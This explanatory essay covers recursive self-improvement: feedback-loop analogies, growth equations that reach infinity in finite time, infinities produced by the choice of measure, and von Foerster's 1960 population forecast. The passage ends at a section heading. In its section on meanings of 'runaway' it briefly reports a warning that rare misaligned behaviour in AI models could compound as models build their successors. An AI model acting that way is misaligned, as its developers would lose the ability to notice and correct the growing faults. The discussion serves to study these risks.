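# Runaway and unphysical dynamics in recursive self-improvement

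## What a self-improvement loop is and what counts as running away

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Humans may still do much of the work. RSI is a feedback loop because its output is also one of its inputs. Feedback loops can amplify a small change into a large one, let it die away, or degrade the system they run through. An AI loop's behavior would depend mainly on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long that help takes to arrive.

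Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is now a subject of company reports as well as speculation. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The newspaper found that companies disagree on what RSI means. Some count any feedback from AI to model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses the term broadly, including cases where humans do almost everything and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The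 broad usage is helpful because calling something RSI then doesn't imply an explosion.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

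A machine that outclasses every human designer can build something better than humans could have built, but it does not follow that it can build something better than itself. An explosion requires that it can, and that every later machine can also build a better successor, with gains that do not shrink too fast and rounds that do not take ever longer. Good's definition guarantees none of these conditions, and most of the modern work on RSI consists of attempts to quantify them.

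Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. It was not, but his argument is about what would follow if one were built, so the missed date does not count against it. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

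### One round of the loop

Good started with a machine that already surpassed every human, but a present-day loop starts with less capable models that do part of a company's AI development work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next).

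A round might begin with a researcher, or the current model, proposing a change to how the company trains its models. The model writes the code and tests the change against the old version at small scale. Researchers decide which changes to keep, and the company trains a successor with them, which can take months. Staff then give the successor the same jobs, so the next round starts with a more capable model.

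Anthropic has a test that isolates the middle of such a round. Staff give Claude the code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This is experimental research on a small scale, but it is not yet RSI, because the faster code trains a small model and does not change Claude. The loop closes only if the improvement is used in training a successor and the successor is better at finding improvements. Anthropic describes full closure, in which agents build and train models themselves, as still in the future. For now humans supply the goals, and the company reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth choosing.

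Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The answer depends on which of two arrangements the phrase describes. In one, a system edits itself by adjusting its own weights (the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned) or rewriting its harness (the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks). In the other, an organisation uses its AI to help build a different AI. The organisation's whole stock of models, code, chips and know-how then improves from round to round, and no single program is the "self".

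An agent that redesigns its own harness may need only seconds for a round, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects such a loop to yield some improvements without taking off. An organisation can change everything that goes into a model, including the chips, but each round takes months or years. A system that damages itself while editing has to make any later edits in its damaged state, whereas a company that trains a bad successor still has the old model and can discard the new one if somebody notices the fault.

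### A microphone and a loudspeaker

A microphone near its own loudspeaker can create a feedback loop. The microphone picks up a faint noise, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone, and the cycle repeats. This is positive feedback, in which a change causes a further change in the same direction.

With positive feedback, a sound can fade away or grow into a howl, depending on how much each trip weakens or strengthens it. If each trip halves the sound's strength, a noise of strength 1 returns as 0.5, then as 0.25, and soon becomes inaudible. If each trip multiplies its strength by 1.5, the noise returns as 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4, and after ten trips it is about 58 times as strong as it was at the start.

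Each trip also takes time. In Ord's version of the example, the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, so the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps that far apart. Ten trips take about one second. At 3 metres they would take about a tenth of a second, so the howl would build ten times as fast even if each trip added no more than before. Ord calls the time a loop takes to go round once its generation time.

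The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum power. The amplifier then cuts off the peaks of the sound wave, so each trip around the loop returns only as much sound as the last, and the noise saturates, holding at a steady, loud level. The early growth doesn't show how loud the howl will get, because the power limit has no effect while the sound is faint.

The same difficulty affects forecasts about AI. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, gains compound while humans keep setting the direction, or AI systems build their successors themselves. The company considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, and it has not yet seen that curve bend. Someone listening to a feedback howl half a second after it starts could make the same observation. The lack of a bend is evidence that the system has not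 yet reached its limit, but only weak evidence about how far away that limit is.

RSI differs from microphone feedback in that the gain can change with each trip round the loop. In microphone feedback, the sound does not alter the amplifier, so the gain per trip stays constant until saturation. In RSI, the model that goes round the loop is, in effect, the amplifier. A better model may find larger improvements than its predecessor did, and may find them sooner, so RSI can allow kinds of growth that microphone feedback cannot.

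### Kinds of growth

The rows below all start at 1 and run for five equal steps of time.

| Growth | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential, always finite | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Super-exponential, infinite at step 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Linear growth adds the same amount at each step. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step, so its percentage rate is constant, here 100% per step. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. The row that ends in 720 grows by 100%, then 200%, then 300% and so on. Its value is finite at every step.

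The bottom row follows the formula 6/(6 − t), where t is the number of steps. Its percentage rate also rises, from 20% in the first step to 100% in the fifth, but the row stays below the linear one until they meet at step 5. It reaches 60 at t = 5.9 and 600 at t = 5.99, and the formula is undefined at t = 6. A quantity that exceeds every bound before a fixed time has a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. Several models of RSI have one because the rate of improvement in these models rises more than in proportion to capability.

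A blow-up could be hard to recognise in advance from numbers as small as those in the bottom row. Five steps of data would show a modest curve with a rising growth rate, but the growth rate rises in both super-exponential rows. Ord points out that super-exponential growth need not lead to a singularity, though a common way of modelling RSI treats the two as the same.

### Three meanings of "runaway"

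In public debate, "runaway" usually means capability that accelerates because of its own earlier gains. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, since AI works much more quickly than humans. Evidence for this kind of runaway would have to come from successive systems and show that earlier gains made later ones larger or quicker.

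A process can be fast and dangerous without meeting that test. Ord gives the example of RSI that follows the same course as human-only progress, but ten times faster. The curve keeps its fundamental shape, but Ord thinks many of the dangers would still be present because AI capabilities would probably speed up relative to safety research and society's ability to respond.

"Runaway" also describes a mathematical result in which the equations of an RSI model reach infinity on a finite date. That infinity is a property of the model, and no laboratory could observe an infinite capability. A loop can run away without this, as the loudspeaker's howl does when it grows exponentially.

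In the remaining sense, the loop amplifies its own errors until the system degrades. Salvaggio compares this to microphone feedback, in which the echoes break apart into noise. The comparison is apt because the howl gets louder as the speech that set it off disappears, and a loop can likewise grow on one measure while it decays on another. He argues that many copies of one model, all with the same training, lack the variety that self-improvement needs and converge on similar tasks. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but did not take feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence that agents get stuck within one project, but it does not show faults growing from one generation of models to the next, which the comparison with a howl would require.

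Anthropic describes a version that does run across generations. Today's models occasionally show misalignment, or behaviour their developers did not intend. The company warns that these rare cases could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Suppose a fault affects one action in 10,000 and each generation of models triples its frequency. After eight generations, it would affect about two actions in three. Scores on capability tests might rise throughout if the fault does not affect the tasks being tested.

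A runaway is a trajectory in which each gain or error causes a larger one in the next round, as long as nothing stops it. This definition covers both accelerating capability and compounding error. It also covers the howl of audio feedback, although the amplifier stops the howl's growth within seconds.

### Unphysical solutions and boundary conditions

A solution is unphysical if it satisfies the equations of a model but no real system could follow it. One example is computational efficiency becoming infinite on a particular date. Some measures can become infinite harmlessly, such as the average time between failures of a machine that has stopped failing. Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes that capability will go to infinity. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before that point. In physics, too, a singularity often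 marks the point where a model must break down and some effect outside it must take over.

How much of the model is accurate depends on when it fails. Suppose a hard limit stops the real system described by 6/(6 − t) at 1,000 times its starting level. The formula reaches 1,000 when t is 5.994, so it could be accurate for 99.9% of the time before its singularity and fail only at the very end. But the limit could just as well be 3 times the starting level, in which case the formula fails after four steps and the steepest growth never happens. The infinity proves that the model fails somewhere before step 6, but it doesn't show when, and it is no reason to dismiss the growth before the failure.

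When an equation has many solutions, a boundary condition is a requirement at the start, end or edges of the problem that determines which ones are allowed. For example, the equation for a vibrating string allows waves of any length, but a guitar string cannot move at its two fixed ends, so only waves that fit between those ends are possible.

In simple growth models, many curves satisfy the same equation, and the AI's capability today determines which one applies. If that curve runs to infinity, a modeller cannot get a bounded solution from the same starting point by imposing a ceiling at the far end, because the equation has no other solution that begins there. The modeller has to change the equation itself by adding a limit that corresponds to the amplifier's maximum power, such as a shortage of computing hardware or a minimum time for each round of the loop.

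## The growth equation that reaches infinity in finite time

Economists and AI researchers who model RSI often start from one differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability measure, which is how good the AI is at AI research or how efficiently it runs, depending on the model. The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how much a rise in A speeds up further progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so at p = 1 the speed also doubles and the percentage growth rate stays constant. As A rises, the percentage rate falls if p is below 1 and climbs if p is above 1.

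### Solutions for different exponents

At p = 1 the solution is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value of A. For any other p, dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

When p is between 0 and 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. For example, p = 0.5 gives a quadratic curve. Growth is linear at p = 0 and slower than linear when p is negative.

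When p is above 1, the term (1−p)kt is negative, so the bracket shrinks towards zero. The outer power is negative too, so A grows without limit as the bracket shrinks. Setting the bracket to zero gives the date of the blow-up:

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

The curves below all start at A₀ = 1 with k = 0.7 per year. At that rate, exponential growth doubles A about once a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
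|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 16 | 61 | – |
| 6 | 9.6 | 67 | 9,500 | – |
| 7 | 12 | 134 | 310 million | – |
| Blow-up | never | never | 7.1 years | 2.9 years |

At p = 1.2, the curve passes a million after 6.7 years and reaches infinity about half a year later. The first tenfold gain takes 2.6 years, and each later one takes 63% as long as the one before it. Infinitely many tenfold gains therefore fit into 7.1 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. At p = 1, every tenfold gain takes 3.3 years, so the curve never reaches infinity in finite time.

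The blow-up date is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. With the same k and starting value, p = 1.02 puts the blow-up 71 years away instead of 7. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses p = 2 to calculate an illustrative date. It assumes that humans are 100 times as intelligent as AI, and that human engineers improve AI exponentially, at the historical pace of computer processors, until it catches up about ten years later. AI then takes over the engineering, and the equation reaches infinity after another 2.2 years, around 2030. With p = 1.2 and the same growth rate at the handover, this final stage would last 10.8 years. Kendiukhov treats 2030 as a lower bound, partly because the feedback could be weaker than he assumed.

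### Where the exponent comes from

Kendiukhov assumed his exponent, but it is possible to derive one from an older theory of research. The economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for technological progress in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Jones uses A for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling A cuts the percentage growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by 29%.

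With a fixed number of researchers, A has the exponent 1 − β, which is below 1, so A cannot even grow exponentially. Jones argued that real economies had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had also grown exponentially.

AI could change this by making research labour one of the things that research improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the derivation. Let C be the amount of computing power and let A now be the AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute yields. Total labour is then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

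dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, this is the original growth equation with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. It blows up when λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give p = 1.2. Researchers have to estimate λ and β from data. If compute also grew, k would rise over time and the blow-up would come sooner.

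The substitution L = CA works because A measures efficiency. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Greater intelligence can't be converted into a number of extra researchers in this way, because a smarter researcher may have ideas that no number of copies of a weaker one would have. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore measure efficiency and start with AI that already does research as well as a human.

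Ord calls the result a labour explosion because the number of workers explodes while the quality of each stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the bound is only as reliable as the equation, and the labour explosion might not happen if λ is smaller than modellers think.

### Infinities in models of the whole economy

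The loop can also run through the rest of the economy. Better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more machines to do research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) studied such loops in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and distinguished two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

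The type of explosion depends on what the machines take over. If they do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the economy's growth rate rises in step with the level of technology. That growth rate climbs exponentially but never becomes infinite, so this is a Type I explosion.

If machines take over research instead, the equation for ideas becomes dA/dt = KA^φ, where K is the stock of machines and φ is the same as 1 − β in Jones's equation. If K grew in proportion to A, this would be the growth equation with p = 1 + φ, and A would reach infinity in finite time whenever φ is above 0. Aghion and colleagues show that this still happens when K grows through investment. The condition φ > 0 requires only that β be below 1, because they also assume that doubling the machines doubles the pace of research (λ = 1).

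Their most surprising result is that output can become infinite in finite time without complete automation. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and φ is one half. Output still becomes infinite if doubling the stock of ideas would raise output by more than 41% with the same machines and workers. Jones has since noted on his own copy that the last step of the published proof is wrong, and he credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct one. The result requires that machines can make up for scarce human labour fairly easily. If they cannot, the tasks left to people constrain everything else and growth does not explode.

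Davidson and colleagues also combine a research loop with an economic one. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

Aghion and colleagues give several reasons for doubting such infinities. One is that φ could be zero or negative, in which case the percentage growth rate no longer rises with A. They suggest that ideas could get harder to find because researchers may have more to learn before they can contribute, or because the best ideas may already be gone. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape the first problem, but it would still face the second. An estimate of β from human research could therefore be too high for AI, and we can't tell from the historical record by how much.

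Another objection is that output may be limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. By the authors' figures, computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Similarly, even if an AI's cognitive abilities went to infinity, any physical tasks that remained essential could limit output unless the AI could improve them without limit too.

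### Roth's model without an explosion

In *Takeoff Speed*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth built an equally simple model that usually has no explosion. An AI does research at a speed proportional to its intelligence, *I*, which depends on *R*, the total research done so far. If *I* is proportional to *R*, both grow exponentially. After 1,000 steps of Roth's simulation, *I* has more than 300 digits.

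If research has diminishing returns, so that I = R^α with α below 1, intelligence grows only as a power of time. It grows linearly when α is 1/2 and quadratically when α is 2/3. If intelligence is instead the logarithm of R, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Roth concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he found unlikely and contrary to experience.

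His model is the growth equation in another form. Written in terms of intelligence alone, it becomes dI/dt = αI^p with p = 2 − 1/α, so p is below 1 when α is below 1. Roth added in a postscript that the model has a singularity when α is above 1. Growth is exponential only when α = 1.

Logarithmic returns can also stop a loop altogether. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gains log(w). Reinvesting that gain brings the total gain to log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first three values are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65. Roth's AI keeps improving slowly under logarithmic returns because its research accumulates, whereas in Yudkowsky's example each round adds only the latest gain to the original w.

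One reader of Roth's post questioned whether I = R is the natural case of no diminishing returns, arguing that a clever trick more often makes a system 10% more efficient than it adds a fixed amount. If every unit of research multiplies I by 1.1, the equation becomes dI/dt = 0.095I², so p = 2. Starting from I = 1, intelligence becomes infinite after about 10.5 units of time. Roth agreed that linear feedback was more plausible if breakthroughs multiply capability, and wrote that he hadn't thought of this.

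This reply weakens Roth's conclusion but doesn't establish an explosion. Each further 10% may take more research than the last, which lowers p. If the research needed for the next 10% grows faster than intelligence, p falls below 1 and Roth's conclusion holds. The same reader cited semiconductors as evidence against that conclusion. Chip performance and research spending have both grown exponentially, but performance has grown faster, which in Roth's model implies an α above 1.

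The reader also pointed out that Roth's AI has a fixed amount of hardware. In a model where the AI can invest in more machines, even weak returns to research can lead to a singularity, though perhaps over years instead of weeks. Aghion and colleagues studied this economic loop.

Another reader replied that progress could jump as the share of the work that needs humans approaches zero, even if ideas are getting harder to find. If people must do a tenth of the work and machines do the rest almost instantly, research can go ten times as fast, and if people must do only a hundredth, a hundred times as fast. The reader acknowledged that the last 10% of a job often takes most of the effort. Such a jump also ends when the human share reaches zero, so any acceleration after that would have to come from the feedback that Roth was modelling.

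### The general test for a blow-up

In all these models the argument turns on whether p is above 1, but nothing guarantees that progress follows a power law. The more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function. The time A takes to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A), so the time it takes to climb all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges, its value is the time at which A becomes infinite. If it diverges, A never becomes infinite. The test requires f to be positive everywhere above A₀, because A would stop rising if f fell to zero. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges only when p is above 1.

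The function f(A) = A log A grows faster than A but eventually more slowly than A^p for any p above 1. Its integral is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no blow-up. The solution is a double exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

With a factor of k = 0.7 in front, the logarithm of A doubles about once a year, so A is roughly squared every year. Starting from 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After ten years A is still finite, but it has about a thousand digits.

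Ord suggests that the function A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. He admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow, since A(log A)² already produces a singularity. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes to go round the feedback loop.

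### What a measured slope can show

Suppose a company measures the percentage increase in its speed of research progress for each 1% increase in A. In the power-law equation this slope is p everywhere, so measuring it over any range would show whether a singularity follows. For other functions the slope changes with A, and the integral depends on all values of A up to infinity.

On a log-log plot, the slope of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which falls from 1.43 at A = 10 to 1.2 at about A = 150 and 1.07 at a million. A company that measured a slope of 1.2 and assumed it would stay constant would wrongly predict that A reaches infinity in finite time.

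Watching the growth itself could be just as misleading. With k = 0.7 and starting from A = 10, the A log A curve has passed 10¹⁶ after four years, while the p = 1.2 curve has reached only about 560,000. Half a year later, the p = 1.2 curve becomes infinite, while the A log A curve remains finite.

A slope below 1 does not rule out a singularity either. Take f(A) = 0.7(A^0.8 + A²/1,000,000), starting from A = 1. For the first 21 years, until A reaches 1,000, the slope stays within 0.01 of 0.8. The squared term eventually dominates, and A becomes infinite in year 68. This function is contrived, but an AI that reached a new level of ability and could suddenly do research in a better way might produce similar growth. The slope could also fall at higher levels. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that returns worsen as software approaches its limits,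 so progress slows.

Ord still counts a measured slope above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as evidence against one, but thinks that evidence is limited. How the slope changes is also useful evidence. For example, a slope that stays at 1.2 while A grows a thousandfold fits a power law much better than it fits A log A.

Noise makes measurement even harder. Kendiukhov's simulated curve for the equation with p = 2 blew up after 25 periods. When he added random fluctuations, some runs blew up after about 26 periods, others after 180, and some did not blow up within the 200 periods he simulated. Strong fluctuations also made the accelerating curve look exponential.

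In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives a practical reason why past slopes may not last. Modellers who use Jones's equation treat λ as constant, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible because some work has to be done in sequence. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to design improvements, then build them, then test them. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software for coordinating teams of AI agents, could raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but that number is limited at any given time.

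The usual way to judge whether an AI loop would explode is to compare past growth in the quality of algorithms with past growth in research inputs. If quality grew faster, λ is greater than β and the equation blows up. In Trammell's model, slower growth in quality still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but faster growth no longer guarantees one. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the explosion happens as before. If it rises more slowly than the effective number of researchers but faster than the technology, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

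Hardly anyone has measured how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would mark the current ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far it can rise.

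## Infinities that come from the measure or the fitted curve

A growth equation with p above 1 reaches infinity because of the feedback it describes. A forecast can also reach infinity when nothing in the AI is running away, if the modeller chose a measure that becomes infinite at an ordinary level of performance or extended a trend with a formula that reaches infinity at a finite point.

### Mean time between failures

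Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it to show how a measure can produce an infinity. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of its tasks today and the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
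| Tasks per failure | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | infinite |

The success rate rises by two percentage points every year. The number of tasks per failure is one divided by the failure rate, or 50/(5 − t), so it becomes infinite in year 5. It also satisfies the growth equation with p = 2, so someone who saw only the bottom row could mistake this steady improvement for an explosion.

Many systems never reach a 100% success rate, but Ord sees nothing paradoxical about one that does. The number of tasks per failure becomes infinite only if the failure rate reaches zero. If the failure rate halved each year instead, that number would double each year but stay finite.

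Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the numbers used to label a situation. Longitude has one at the North Pole. An explorer who walks steadily past the pole, one metre from it, crosses almost 180 degrees of longitude in a few dozen steps, but nothing unusual happens to the explorer.

The best-known case is Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. In coordinates suited to a falling observer, every quantity is finite at the horizon, and the observer passes through it. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates, and Ord calls that kind essential.

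Similarly, if a second reasonable measure of an AI system stays finite on the date when the first becomes infinite, we may learn little about the system from the infinity. The AI may also keep improving after that date, just as the falling observer keeps moving inwards. It might learn to do harder tasks, or the same tasks with less computing power, and a count of tasks per failure would not measure either improvement.

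### Which results depend on the scale

Progress can look linear or exponential depending on the units used to measure it. Researchers rate chess programs by Elo score, and top programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, which is linear progress on that scale. Elo is logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds by about 1.8 every year. Its progress is exponential when measured in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

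If A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends partly on how it is measured, as does whether research has increasing or diminishing returns.

A blow-up is more robust to a change of measure. The earlier example 6/(6 − t) becomes infinite at step 6, and so does its logarithm, though much more slowly. A millionth of a step before step 6, the formula gives 6 million, and its base-10 logarithm is only 6.8. The logarithm still passes every bound before step 6, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

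The growth exponent changes when A is rescaled by raising it to a power. If A follows the growth equation with exponent p, then A^m follows it with exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m, for any positive m. A company that measures p = 1.2 for A would find 1.4 if it used the square root of A, and 1.1 if it used the square. All three exponents are above 1, so they all imply a blow-up, and on the same date. Two research groups could therefore report quite different exponents while agreeing about the underlying growth. On a logarithmic scale, the curve doesn't follow a power law, so there is no exponent to compare.

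This agreement breaks down when one measure has a ceiling and the other does not, as with reliability and time between failures. It can also break down when one measure covers fewer abilities than the other. Many models of RSI track computational efficiency, but Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make an AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, performance might level off however much effective computing power the system has.

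### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon, has this weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

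The horizon can rise sharply even when success rates barely change. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-minute tasks, and its success rate falls by a fixed number of percentage points each time the task length doubles.

| Points lost per doubling | 50% time horizon | Success on 17-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 17,500 hours | 70% |
| 1 | 18 billion hours | 80% |
| 0 | infinite | 90% |

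Real success rates fall along an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, but a flattening slope has the same effect. The model in the last row has an infinite horizon even though it still fails one task in ten.

Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean that an AI does the benchmark's kinds of tasks with perfect reliability, however long they are. As the table shows, at the 50% threshold even less than perfect reliability would give an infinite horizon. He points out that such a system might still learn slowly from new examples, fail to learn on the job or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind. He also doubts that this infinity could drive a runaway, because the horizon measures how long an AI can work without failing, not how fast it works. A very long horizon would still let a company hand over whole projects, but the date the horizon became infinite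 would have no special importance.

### Von Foerster's population curve

An infinite population, however, would be infinite on any scale, so when a population forecast reaches infinity, the error must be in the formula. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist working in cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), published the most famous such forecast with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958.

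Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster in percentage terms. They made the growth rate a power of the population N and let the data set the power. The result is the growth equation with N in place of A and p = 2.01. Its solution is

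N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. Because the power is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the years remaining halve. The fitted date falls in mid-November 2026, with an error of 5.5 years either way. The paper named Friday 13 November, which von Foerster chose partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

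Von Foerster was not predicting an infinite population, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said so the year his paper was published. But he never admitted in print that he was joking, and the historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster was eventually fooled by deadpan humor himself. He sent *Science* a withering reply to a critical letter, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his reply.

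The formula's values for the start of each year stand below beside United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987, *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The curves crossed a few years later. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the crossing to around 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, has the population still ahead in 1994. The curves were so close in those years that small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

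The law behind the curve had failed long before that. It requires the percentage growth rate to rise whenever the population grows, but the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), puts the peak in the early 1960s. The equation did not account for families choosing to have fewer children, which they began to do even as they grew richer and technology kept improving. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

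The population stayed on or above the curve for about 25 years after its growth rate began to fall, because it had started above the curve and a total takes a long time to reflect a change in its growth rate. Anyone checking the forecast in 1985 would have done better to plot the growth rate against the population than to compare the population with the curve. The same check would work for an AI trend.

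The curve that von Foerster and his students fitted to world population rises about 28-fold over the 1,958 years before their last data point and without limit in the 69 years after it. They thought the extrapolation modest because it extended the time span by only 4%. A day before the curve becomes infinite, it gives about 62 trillion people. UA.News describes the forecast as exponential, but an exponential curve would have been far more accurate. One that started from the formula's own population and growth rate in 1960 gives 6.8 billion for 2020.

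The fitted date was also much less certain than its error of 5.5 years implied. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the curve with later data, finds that a singularity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power changes from 0.99 to 1.17. The error described the scatter of the data around one formula and did not account for the possibility that growth would stop following it.

On the day itself, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" on threats to civilisation and the value of such forecasts. Some argued that a warning can turn out false because it prompts people to act, as happened with warnings about the ozone layer. Von Foerster wanted lower birth rates, and his paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. There is no good evidence that his curve helped to lower birth rates, and by Cohen's dating the population growth rate was already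 at its peak when people first read the paper.

### Roodman's fit to economic history

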